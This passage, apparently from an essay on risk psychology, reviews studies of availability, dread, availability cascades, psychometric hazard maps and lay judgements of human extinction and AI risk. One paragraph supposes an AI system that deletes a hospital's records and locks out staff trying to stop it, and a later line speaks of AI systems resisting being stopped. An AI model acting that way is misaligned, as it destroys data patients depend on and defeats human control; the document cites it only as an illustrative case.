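| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.41 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 0.45 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 0.27 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.05 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.05 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 0.77 |
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 80,779 | 0.05 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues distinguish two errors in these answers. People in this group overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, with the switch at about 800 deaths a year. They may have started from a middling number and adjusted it too little, which would explain the pattern without vividness. A second group, whose reference figure was 1,000 deaths from electrocution, gave lower estimates than the first for 34 of the 41 causes.

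The other error concerns particular causes of death. The researchers fitted a curve showing what people typically guessed for a cause of a given frequency. The estimate for homicide was 2.1 times its value on the curve, and the estimate for diabetes was only about a third of its value. Most of the causes that people overestimated relative to the curve were sensational, and most of those they underestimated were what Lichtenstein and colleagues call quiet killers. People still underestimated the actual number of homicides by more than half, but they underestimated diabetes deaths far more, which is the evidence for availability.

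Retellings can make the error look larger than it was. Yudkowsky writes in *Availability*, an essay on Read the Sequences, that suicide is twice as frequent as homicide. In the mortality figures that Lichtenstein and colleagues used, the ratio was 1.3 to 1.

To find out where the errors came from, Lichtenstein and colleagues counted deaths reported in the local newspaper on 184 days. Homicides appeared nearly ten times as often as suicides, although suicides were more common. The newspaper reported no deaths from diabetes, breast cancer or tuberculosis. The number of reported deaths correlated at 0.59 with how far the first group's estimates lay above or below the curve. This correlation is consistent with news coverage distorting judgement but doesn't prove it, because editors may choose stories about dangers that readers already find gripping.

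Memory may also mislead people about conditions that are common but seldom fatal, such as asthma. Lichtenstein and colleagues proposed that people underestimated deaths from these conditions because most patients survive, so the cases that come to mind are not deaths. People might similarly underestimate harm from chatbots, since almost everyone who knows a chatbot user knows one who has come to no harm.

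Warning people about availability did not help. The researchers told 30 students that memorable and widely publicised causes tend to seem more common than they are and asked them to avoid the error, but these students did no better than others who had received no warning. In a second attempt, students tried to improve on earlier participants' wrong answers. Those who had read an explanation of the likely sources of error moved closer to the truth 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who had not. If the same is true of AI, telling people that their fear comes from the news will not by itself improve their estimate of the danger.

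### Recall and feeling compared

A murder is both easy to remember and frightening, so the 1978 results could reflect feeling as well as memory. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, tested the two explanations against each other. Under their availability rule, people judge a cause of death to be more common if they can recall more deaths from it among their family, friends and acquaintances, regardless of how easily they recall them. Under their affect rule, people judge the cause they dread more to be more common.

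In the first study, 33 students in Basel compared every possible pair of 24 cancers and judged which killed more people in Switzerland. They also reported how many deaths from each cancer they could recall in their social circle, and rated the cancers on 12 qualities connected with dread. Among pairs for which both rules made a prediction, the availability rule matched 74.0% of the students' choices and the affect rule matched 54.4%, little better than chance.

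The students also said how much the government should spend to prevent one death from each cancer. The two rules did about equally well on these answers, at 60.3% for availability and 61.9% for affect. Feelings had more influence here than on the students' judgments of how many deaths each cancer causes. Someone may therefore correctly think a danger is rare and still want a great deal of money spent on it.

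Most of the time, though, the students had no relevant deaths to recall. The availability rule made a prediction for only 25% of the pairs, and the affect rule for 64%. Pachur and colleagues found that affect could help predict choices when recall could not. Human extinction has no past cases, so judgements about it may depend more on feeling or imagined scenarios.

In a second study, 85 students judged the same 41 causes of death that Lichtenstein and colleagues had used. This time they also reported cases they remembered from news, films and novels. They recalled an average of 126 flood deaths from those sources and almost none from their own circle. Yet their median estimate was 15 flood deaths a year in Switzerland, where the official average was zero. Pachur and colleagues concluded that cases from the media played a negligible role and that cases from people's own circles best predicted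 the students' judgments.

Those personal cases also usually pointed to the right answer. When students could recall more deaths from one cause than the other in their own circle, that cause was the more common one in 81.5% of pairs. Adding cases from the media reduced this to 69.0%. The heuristic's accuracy therefore depends on where the remembered cases come from.

The two studies reach different conclusions about the influence of news. Lichtenstein and colleagues counted what a newspaper printed, while Pachur and colleagues counted what students could remember from the media, and neither study varied what people saw. Pachur and colleagues' Swiss result may understate the media's influence on how people judge AI risks. People can compare news of floods with what has happened to people they know, but few know anyone whom an AI system has seriously harmed, so they may rely on reported cases.

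### How one case becomes a public alarm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran describe how public discussion can increase the effect of a memorable case. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), they define an availability cascade as a self-reinforcing process in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it. The process involves both how people recall information and how they influence each other.

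1. A striking event or claim receives publicity.
2. People who know little about the danger take other people's concern as evidence that it is serious, and express concern themselves. Kuran and Sunstein call this an informational cascade.
3. As more people talk about the danger, examples come to mind more easily and it seems more likely.
4. Some people who have doubts keep quiet, or claim to be worried, because they do not want to look ignorant or callous. This is a reputational cascade, and it makes agreement look wider than it is.
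5. Journalists and politicians respond to the apparent agreement. Their stories, hearings and laws remind everyone of the danger, and the process continues from the second step.

Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who deliberately try to start such a process. One of their main examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, where residents learned in the 1970s that they were living beside a chemical dump. Lois Gibbs, a resident, organised a campaign that attracted national coverage. The government moved hundreds of families away, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law on hazardous waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the evidence of harm to health did not justify the scale of the alarm. Their account is a case history, so it cannot show how people would have responded to the same evidence without the campaign.

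A calculation shows why agreement in a cascade is weak evidence. Suppose that each person has private evidence that is right two times in three, and that people state their opinions one after another. If the first two agree, the third should join them even if his or her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone later is in the same position. The first two are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, the next two people start afresh. The crowd therefore ends up right 80% of the time, however many people join, compared with 67% for one person alone.

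The crowd in this example is right more often than not, so finding a cascade does not show that the danger is not real. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns to publicise a danger can do good. A cascade can also spread indifference, if people see that nobody else is worried and keep their own worries to themselves. A critic using the idea against either AI camp would need to show that people were copying each other and had little evidence of their own.

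### The map of hazards

People do not judge how risky a danger is only by how common they think it is. Pachur and colleagues cite a 1979 study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in which people estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest annual deaths of any hazard, yet rated it the riskiest. Research in the psychometric paradigm, a survey method in which people rate many hazards on many qualities, tries to explain such differences.

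Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, describe the method. Researchers first ask people how risky and how acceptable various activities and technologies are, and how strictly governments should regulate them. They then ask about the qualities of each hazard. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), used 30 activities and technologies and nine qualities:

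- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death follows at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- how much control people have over it
- whether it is new or familiar
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely the consequences are to be fatal

The researchers average the ratings across people, which in this case gives 30 × 9 = 270 numbers. Many of the qualities go together. Hazards that people consider hard to control, for example, often also seem likely to kill many people at once. Factor analysis uses these correlations to replace the qualities with a smaller number of underlying dimensions. With two dimensions, the model has the form

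z<sub>ij</sub> ≈ a<sub>j</sub>D<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>j</sub>U<sub>i</sub>

where z<sub>ij</sub> is the average rating of hazard i on quality j, on a standardised scale. D<sub>i</sub> and U<sub>i</sub> are the hazard's scores on the two dimensions, and a<sub>j</sub> and b<sub>j</sub> are loadings, which measure how closely the quality is related to each dimension. Each hazard then needs only two scores instead of nine ratings, and the researchers can plot it as a point on a map.

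Slovic's 1987 article presents a larger map of 81 hazards, based on 18 qualities. The horizontal dimension is dread risk, which here also includes an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The vertical dimension is unknown risk, which combines qualities such as being new, unobservable, delayed and poorly understood. Reactor accidents score high on both dimensions and bicycles score low on both. Microwave ovens score high only on unknown risk, and handguns only on dread risk. AI was not on the map, though later surveys have asked people to rate it on similar qualities.

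Dread was the better predictor of public attitudes. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Clahsen and colleagues note that studies have repeatedly found a third dimension, the number of people exposed.

Even when the map fits well, factor analysis can only find dimensions among the qualities that researchers chose to include. A correlation between dread and perceived risk also does not show which causes the other. People may consider nuclear power risky because they dread it, or dread it because they believe it is risky.

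### Averages and individuals

In studies of this kind, the qualities of hazards often explain most of the variance in perceived risk, but the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg points out that this is variance in average ratings. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he reports that the psychometric model explains only around 20% of the variance in individuals' ratings. He also found that the model did somewhat better when it included whether people see a hazard as tampering with nature.

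Averaging can produce such a gap without any change in how people think. Suppose each rating is the sum of a part everyone shares, with a variance of 1 across hazards, and a personal part, with a variance of 4. Suppose dread predicts the shared part perfectly and the personal part not at all. Dread then explains 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variance in one person's ratings. If 100 people's personal parts are independent, averaging their ratings reduces the personal variance to 0.04, so dread explains 1/(1 + 0.04), or 96%, of the variance in the averages.

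The studies of causes of death show the same effect. In Lichtenstein and colleagues' first experiment, the student group's average ratios correlated with the true ratios at 0.69 (48% of the variance), while the median correlation for an individual was 0.45 (20%). Pachur and colleagues report correlations of 0.92 (85%) for median estimates in their second study and 0.68 (46%) for the average individual.

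Defenders of the psychometric method reply that it was designed to explain differences between hazards. Explaining why society regulates nuclear power more strictly than X-rays requires knowing how people generally see the two, and averages show this. Michael Siegrist, Carmen Keller and Henk Kiers addressed the objection more directly in *A New Look at the Psychometric Paradigm of Perception of Hazards* (2005) by analysing people, hazards and qualities together, without averaging across people first. They found dimensions much like those on the earlier maps, along with differences between individuals.

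Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. Dread may explain why the public as a whole finds AI more worrying than bicycles, but this does not show that dread explains why one person puts extinction first and another puts biased software first. Those two people are judging the same technology differently, and averaging across people removes such differences. Accusing one camp of bias would require evidence about the individuals in it.

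### Driving after 11 September

The map of hazards comes from questionnaires, but the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer looked for the effects of dread in what people did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He reasoned that if Americans avoided flying and drove instead, more of them would die on the roads, because driving is more dangerous over long distances.

In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), Gigerenzer compared the last three months of 2001 with the same months of earlier years. He estimated that about 350 additional people died on the roads, more than died aboard the four hijacked planes. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) extended the comparison to a full year and raised the estimate to about 1,500. Air travel fell, traffic on interstate highways rose, and fatal crashes were above the earlier average in every month.

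About 42,000 people died on US roads in 2001, so 1,500 extra deaths amount to less than 4% of a year's total. Changes in weather, drinking or the economy could account for some of them. In *Driving Fatalities after 9/11* (2009), Garrick Blalock and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for other influences. They estimated 327 additional deaths a month in late 2001, nearly three times Gigerenzer's figure for those months, and as many as 2,300 in total. The estimates are much more consistent on the direction of the effect than on its size.

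Jenny Su and colleagues found in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (2009) that the increase in traffic deaths was concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks, where more of the fatal crashes also involved alcohol or drugs. They argued that stress had made people drive worse, and that a nationwide move from planes to cars did not explain this pattern.

Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in *9/11, Act II* (2012) by comparing states, and found that deaths had risen most where driving had risen most. Distance from New York somewhat influenced the increase in driving, but highway miles and registered cars per inhabitant influenced it more. This supports the idea that people drove instead of flying, although stress could have added to the deaths.

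Alejandro López-Rousseau found that people in Spain took fewer trains after the March 2004 bombing of commuter trains in Madrid, but they did not drive more and road deaths did not rise. Dread may make people avoid something, but whether they are worse off depends on what they do instead.

It is also hard to say how many of the Americans who drove instead of flying made a mistake, given what they knew then. In October 2001, nobody knew whether more hijackings would follow, and longer security checks gave people an ordinary reason to avoid short flights. Flying looks obviously safer in hindsight because no more attacks followed.

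The case resembles the distraction hypothesis in that people who avoided a dreaded danger increased their exposure to an ordinary one. It differs because a traveller who gives up a flight but still makes the journey must travel another way, whereas someone who begins to worry about AI catastrophe can keep worrying about fraud and discrimination.

### Predictions about AI

Availability should make people worry more about AI harms with recent, reported cases, especially cases close to home, and less about events that have never happened. Dread should make them worry more about sudden mass death than about chronic harm of equal size. Suppose a fault in one AI system causes an explosion that kills 1,100 people, while another system's errors in hospitals kill three people a day for a year. The totals are nearly the same, but the explosion would probably cause much more fear.

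| Concern | Effect of availability | Effect of dread |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake or fraud with a named victim | Raises concern while the case is recent | Weak, because few victims die and they suffer one at a time |
| Biased hiring software | Lowers concern, because victims may never know | Weak, because the harm is chronic and not fatal |
| Sudden AI takeover | Lowers concern for lack of cases, unless a vivid scenario replaces them | Strong, because it would be involuntary, uncontrollable and fatal to many |
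| Gradual loss of human control | Lowers concern, because there is no single event to picture | Uncertain, because it would be uncontrollable but not sudden |

The two tendencies have opposite effects on how people perceive a sudden takeover. The public might see it as unlikely to kill anyone soon but still very risky, which is how people in the 1979 study saw nuclear power. If so, survey respondents could appear to have little concern about an AI catastrophe when asked how likely it is, but a great deal when asked how frightening it is.

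Dread may also stop growing at death tolls far below extinction. Mirta Galesic and Rocio Garcia-Retamero found in *The Risks We Dread* (2012) that people feared dangers that could kill 100 people more than dangers that could kill 10, but did not fear dangers that could kill 1,000 any more than those that could kill 100. People could therefore dread extinction much more than a chronic harm, but no more than a large industrial accident.

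Slovic argued in 1987 that an accident has a greater social effect when people see it as a sign of worse to come. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it contributed to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power. A train crash that kills many people has much less effect beyond its victims, because people think they already understand trains.

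Suppose an AI system assigned to tidy a hospital's records deletes them and locks out the staff who try to stop it. Someone focused on present harms may see a company that sold a hospital an unsafe product, while someone focused on catastrophic risk may see an early case of a machine resisting human control. Both will later recall the incident easily, but as evidence for different dangers.

Both may also forget the cases in which nothing happened. Tversky and Kahneman describe a clinician who wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. Patients who attempted suicide are easier to remember than depressed patients who did not, so the clinician may compare the patient with the wrong group. To learn how often AI systems resist being stopped, people would also need to count the times staff stopped a system without difficulty, which seldom make the news. Even that count would cover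 only existing systems, and a much more capable one might behave differently.

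## Experiments on how people judge human extinction

Experiments about birds, refugee camps and electric shocks are a poor guide to how people judge human extinction, so several teams have asked people directly how bad extinction would be, how likely it is, how high a priority preventing it should be, and how to divide money among several threats. Most of the questions cover extinction from any cause and mention AI only as one example, if at all. Participants answered them before the end of 2024, so the results cannot reflect the AI incidents of 2026.

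### Extinction and near-extinction

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is the best outcome and the death of everyone the worst. Parfit asked whether the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars. He expected most people to say yes, but he thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would also prevent everything humanity might have gone on to do.

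In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's prediction on 2,507 people from the British public, the US public and the University of Oxford. They replaced peace with "no catastrophe" and the wars with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the death toll in the middle outcome to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who gave the expected order then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the step from 80% deaths to 100% was worse than the step from none to 80%.

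Parfit's prediction was right. Only 23% of the British public, 19% of the US public and 37% of the Oxford students found extinction uniquely bad. These figures exclude people who ranked the outcomes in some other order (17% of the British group, 12% of the US group and 34% of the students).

Whether going from 80% dead to extinction is a greater loss than going from no deaths to 80% depends on the value of the lost future. Let the deaths of everyone alive count as a loss of 1, and let F be the value of the lost future on the same scale. The first 80% of deaths are then a loss of 0.8, and going from there to extinction is a loss of 0.2 + F. The second loss is greater only if F is more than 0.6, meaning that losing the future is more than 60% as bad as killing everyone alive. (With Parfit's 99%, F would have to be more than 0.98.) The philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of humanity's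 potential is 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. If each counts as much as a present life, F is about 1.25 million. If people who are never born lose nothing, F may be close to zero.

The majority's answer is therefore not evidence of scope insensitivity. Someone who counts every death equally gets 0.8 for the first step and 0.2 for the second, while someone whose feelings grow with the number of deaths to the power 0.3 gets about 0.94 and 0.06. Both say the first step is worse. People's answers depend on how much weight they give to future generations, and a person can give those generations little weight without misjudging any number.

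### What changes the answer

Schubert and colleagues suspected that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long term. They wrote four other versions of the question to test this.

- In the zebra version, the catastrophes killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras, which the researchers expected to arouse less feeling for the individual victims.
- In the sterility version, the catastrophes left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children but killed nobody.
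- The reminder version asked people to consider the long-term consequences. It pointed out that humanity could recover from the loss of 80% of its members and have a long future, but could not recover from extinction.
- The utopia version promised that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness.

The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad. The last column shows results for a separate group of 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Existential risk covers extinction and anything else that would drastically limit humanity's potential.

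| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The zebra and sterility results fit the idea that sympathy for the victims draws attention away from the future, though the US increase for sterility was not statistically significant. The zebra result could also be explained by many people valuing zebras mainly as a species and humans mainly as individuals, a view they may still hold after careful thought.

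The reminder doubled the percentage in both countries. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people neglect long-term consequences unless someone mentions them. But the reminder also supplied information, since participants might otherwise have assumed that a world with 80% of its people dead would never recover. It may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. After reading the reminder, participants were very unlikely to have overlooked the future, yet half of the British and about 60% of the Americans still considered the first step worse.

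Some of them may doubt that the future is worth so much. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. Participants expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and the better they expected it to be, the worse they thought extinction would be (a correlation of 0.51). That correlation fits the large effect of the utopia version, which removed doubt about the quality of the future.

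Without a prompt, 86% of people who put existential risk first (24 of 28) made this judgement, compared with 23% of the public. The sample is small, but the group's true figure is very unlikely to be anywhere near the public's. Schubert and colleagues recruited the group through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and through social media groups about existential risk. They suggest that the judgement may be a key motive for working to prevent extinction. Members may also have come to the judgement after joining, by learning Parfit's argument.

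These results give some support to the catastrophic-risk camp's claim that the public overlooks the future. The reminder raised the share of the British public who found extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 50%, less than halfway to the 86% among people who put existential risk first. A longer discussion might have raised it further. Schubert and colleagues also found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which is suggestive but only a correlation. Much of the remaining gap may be a moral disagreement about people who do not yet exist.

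That disagreement matters less for policy than it may seem. A person who gives no weight to future generations still has reason to prevent the deaths of eight billion living people, and that reason gets stronger as extinction becomes more likely.

### How likely and how important

In five studies conducted between July 2022 and March 2024, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked about the likelihood of human extinction as well as its badness (*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 2026). In four of the studies, they also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to become the very highest priority of governments and society. The table gives the median answers, using only the control groups of the two experiments.

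| Study | Participants | Estimated chance of extinction | Chance required for top priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, United States, July 2022 | 185 | 5% | 30% |
| 1b, China, February 2023 | 143 | 15% | 40% |
| 2, United States, March 2024 | 251 | 5% | Not asked |
| 3, United States, January 2023 | 1,000 in two groups | – | 20% |
| 4, United States, March 2023 | 568 in two groups | 12% | 22% |

The averages, 20% in Study 1a and 15% in Study 2, were much higher than the medians because some people gave very large estimates. Coleman and colleagues had expected lower estimates in China, but the Chinese median was higher than the American one, though not significantly. About two-thirds of participants in both countries said extinction within a century would be bad, and most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad.

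In Study 1a, 71% of participants thought the chance of extinction was lower than it would need to be for preventing it to be the top priority. Yet 63% of the same people agreed that preventing it should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", so at least a third must have given both answers. It is easy to agree with a statement about one danger when you don't have to weigh it against anything else. Schubert and colleagues also asked their preliminary sample whether work on extinction risk deserved funding more than areas such as education and health care, and found similar support. The average answer was 5.43 out of 7, in favor of work on extinction risk.

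Study 2 made the competition explicit by asking people to rank eight issues for society from 1 (most important) to 8.

| Issue | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 |

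Extinction ranked sixth on average, but people disagreed widely about it. The standard deviation of its ranks was 2.73, the largest for any issue. It would have been 2.29 if every position had been equally likely. The higher figure means that many people must have placed extinction near the top and many others near the bottom, with few in the middle.

On average, Americans ranked familiar social problems ahead of extinction. None of the other seven issues was an AI harm, so the ranking does not show where they would put deepfakes or biased software, which could easily have ranked below extinction.

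### What a layperson's 5% means

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute casts doubt on whether people regard extinction as a serious possibility, as the estimate of 5% seems to imply. The institute ran the survey alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (generalists with strong records of accurate prediction) estimated the chances of various catastrophes. Ezra Karger of the institute describes the results in a September 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

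The institute first asked several hundred members of the public to estimate the probability of extinction by 2100. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. It then showed the same people a list of events with known probabilities, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X".

| Extinction by 2100 | First answer | Expected deaths among 8 billion people | Answer as "1 in X" | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
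|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 400 million | 1 in 15 million | About 530 |
| From AI | 2% | 160 million | 1 in 30 million | About 270 |

The second estimate for AI is 600,000 times smaller than the first. Anyone comparing present harms with extinction by expected value would reach opposite conclusions from the two estimates. At 2%, extinction from AI outweighs almost any present harm. At 1 in 30 million, a medical software fault certain to kill 1,000 people would outweigh it, not counting future generations.

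The survey changed both the answer format and the list of examples, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The examples certainly had some influence. In a follow-up, the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several people then chose the lowest number that remained. Karger says these people might be badly miscalibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low.

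The percentage format probably has the opposite effect. Most people see percentages in settings such as elections and weather forecasts, where they range from about 5% to 95%, so 1% or 2% can feel like the smallest sensible answer. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. She told an interviewer that she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%, which would have sounded pessimistic on its own.

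Neither format shows what people really believe, and many probably have no precise belief. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. People may therefore have a fairly stable sense of how AI compares with other threats, even though their absolute numbers can change by a factor of several hundred thousand when the format changes. In 80,000 Hours' interview, Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the "1 in X" questions on experts or superforecasters. The effect on them could be smaller because they are more used to small probabilities.

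This weakens any argument that relies on the exact numbers in Coleman and colleagues' studies, which all used percentages. A participant who answered 5% and then 30% may have meant only that extinction is unlikely and would have to become a real prospect before it took priority over everything else. It would be as unfair to accuse that person of ignoring 400 million expected deaths (5% of eight billion) as to cite the 5% as proof that the public shares the catastrophic-risk camp's fears.

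### Two attempts to change priorities

Two of Coleman and colleagues' studies were experiments, which can show more about how people reason than a single estimate. In Study 3, the researchers tried to make people notice how much larger extinction is than other disasters. Half of the 1,000 participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million people and said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority. They then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world. The other half answered only the question about the world.

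When participants thought about the city first, the median chance of extinction they required fell from 20% to 9.5%. All participants then said how they would divide limited resources between extinction and each of five current issues: healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness. The scale ran from −3 (the current issue) to +3 (extinction). The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

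Coleman and colleagues conclude that people do not base their priorities mainly on how likely they think extinction is and how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. The experiment gives this conclusion only limited support, because few participants changed their answers enough to test it. The city question reduced the share of people whose required chance was higher than their estimate from 75.1% to 62.7%, so only about 12% of participants crossed the point at which, by their own standards, extinction should become the top priority. If each of them had moved one point towards extinction and nobody else had moved, the average would have risen by 0.12, close to the observed 0.10. The experiment makes a large general shift unlikely, but it could easily have missed a real change in a small group.

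Study 4 tested whether people would give extinction more priority if they understood expected value. About half of the 568 participants took a 10-to-15-minute training course, where they learned to calculate expected values from examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. About 85% of them got at least two of the three practice problems right. The researchers then told the trained participants to use expected value in the rest of the survey.

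| Measure | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimated chance of extinction | 12% | 5% |
| Median required chance | 22% | 20% |
| Share whose required chance was above their estimate | 60.9% | 77.0% |
| Average priority, from −3 to +3 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

The training was meant to make people take unlikely disasters with enormous stakes more seriously. Instead, it lowered their estimates of the chance of extinction and did not change the required chance or their priorities. Coleman and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, may already have been reasoning in roughly this way, or may have priorities too fixed for a calculation to change. Two effects could also have cancelled out. Someone who gave more weight to the stakes but came to think extinction less than half as likely might end up with the same priority as before.

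The control groups give another reason to doubt that people's priorities on this scale are as stable as the two failed interventions suggest. Their average was +0.54 in Study 3 and −0.68 in Study 4, although both samples were Americans from the same online platform, surveyed two months apart. That gap is more than ten times as large as the effect of either intervention. Everyone in Study 3 had just read about a risk that would certainly kill the whole world's population if it happened, which may have made extinction seem more pressing. Chance differences between the samples could also have contributed.

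### Scope insensitivity and other explanations

People who fear an AI catastrophe may see scope insensitivity in these results. The best evidence for it is how likely a risk had to be before participants would make it the top priority. If only the number of deaths mattered, someone who would prioritize a risk to a city of one million at a 10% chance should prioritize a risk to the world's eight billion people at a chance 8,000 times lower, or 1 in 80,000. Yet the people who had just thought about the city still required a median chance of 9.5% for the world.

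A required chance of 30% corresponds to 2.4 billion expected deaths. A person who counts only deaths could defend such a high figure if some other priority would save billions of lives. Improvements to healthcare or education in one country would not save that many. But Coleman and colleagues list several other reasons why people might not put extinction first.

One possible explanation is concern for people who are alive now. Participants may think relieving present suffering is more urgent than safeguarding humanity's future, though Coleman and colleagues say they did not examine this rigorously. Concern for living people is only a partial explanation, because extinction would kill them too. It better explains the views of someone who imagines extinction in the 2090s, when many of today's adults will have died of other causes. It also fits someone who believes that a person who is certainly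 suffering today has a stronger claim to help than a person who might be killed later. A critic would have to argue against that belief as a moral principle. People who prioritize present AI harms could apply the same principle to victims of AI.

People may also choose healthcare over preventing extinction because they doubt that anything would work. In Study 1a, 92% of participants said that humanity could take actions that would reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly, but "slightly" covers an enormous range. A programme that lowered the chance of extinction from 5% to 4% would save 80 million expected lives, while one that lowered it from 5% to 4.999999% would save 80. Two people who agree that the risk is 5% can therefore disagree by a factor of a million about the value of working on it, and the one who chooses healthcare may still be taking the number of lives at stake into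 account. Others may believe that extinction is inevitable, so prevention only delays it.

People may also use a different standard from expected value. Coleman and colleagues mention theories that allow for risk aversion, and precautionary principles that put avoiding extinction above other goals. Someone who followed such a principle would rank extinction higher than they would by expected value, so precaution cannot explain why it came sixth. A dislike of wasted effort could explain it, because money spent on preventing extinction will probably make no difference. Humanity will probably either survive without it or die out despite it, while money spent on a clinic will almost certainly help someone.

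If priorities really are fixed, that would be a different fault from scope insensitivity. Someone with fixed priorities does not respond to the number of victims, the probability or anything else in the calculation, and would be just as hard to persuade if the evidence favoured present harms.

The experiments so far support a limited form of the charge. People's stated thresholds for action change far too little with the number of lives at stake, unless their doubts about prevention happen to grow at the same rate as that number. It is unclear whether this insensitivity explains their actual priorities, because no study has measured the same participants' moral views about present and future people, beliefs about particular remedies, and priorities.

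### Dividing money among catastrophes

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, studied how well people pursue the goal of preventing extinction, leaving aside how much extinction matters. Their participants faced several independent threats, each of which could end humanity. Humanity survives only if it escapes every threat, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one, or s<sub>1</sub> × s<sub>2</sub> for two threats.

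Because the chances of surviving each threat are multiplied together, a project that adds fewer percentage points to one of them can do more for the overall chance of survival. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another, which gives a 1.6% chance of surviving both. A project that raises the 4% to 9% brings the overall chance to 9% × 40% = 3.6%. A project that raises the 40% to 80% brings it to 4% × 80% = 3.2%, even though it looks far better, with a gain of 40 percentage points against 5. The first project does more because it multiplies the chance of survival by 2.25, while the second doubles it.

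Elga and colleagues worked out the best way to divide a budget in such cases. They define a threat's addressability, *a*, as the amount by which spending the whole budget on it would raise the probability of surviving it, and they assume that every dollar spent on a given threat has the same effect. Threats with a lower ratio *s/a* should then get more money. This means a threat should get more if money does more to reduce it or if humanity is less likely to survive it.

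Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of surviving threat A and a 50% chance of surviving threat B, and spending the whole budget on either threat would raise the chance of surviving it by 30 percentage points.

| Allocation | Chance of surviving A | Chance of surviving B | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on A | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Half on each | 35% | 65% | 22.75% |
| Everything on B | 20% | 80% | 16% |

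When money works equally well against both threats, the best plan makes the two survival probabilities as equal as possible, for the same reason that a square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter.

In the experiments, 2,072 Americans played the director of an organisation that tries to prevent human extinction. Each participant worked through six problems from a set of 120. In each problem, they divided $100 million among three projects, each addressing a different disaster, to minimise the chance that any of the disasters would happen. The instructions gave the probability of each disaster and how far the money would reduce it.

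Participants divided the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 when one project gets everything and about 1.10 when all three get equal shares. The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, while participants' allocations in the first experiment averaged 1.03. For example, a split of $64 million, $29 million and $7 million has an entropy of about 0.83, and a split of $50 million, $29 million and $21 million has an entropy of about 1.03. Savers do something similar when they spread their pension contributions evenly across the funds on offer.

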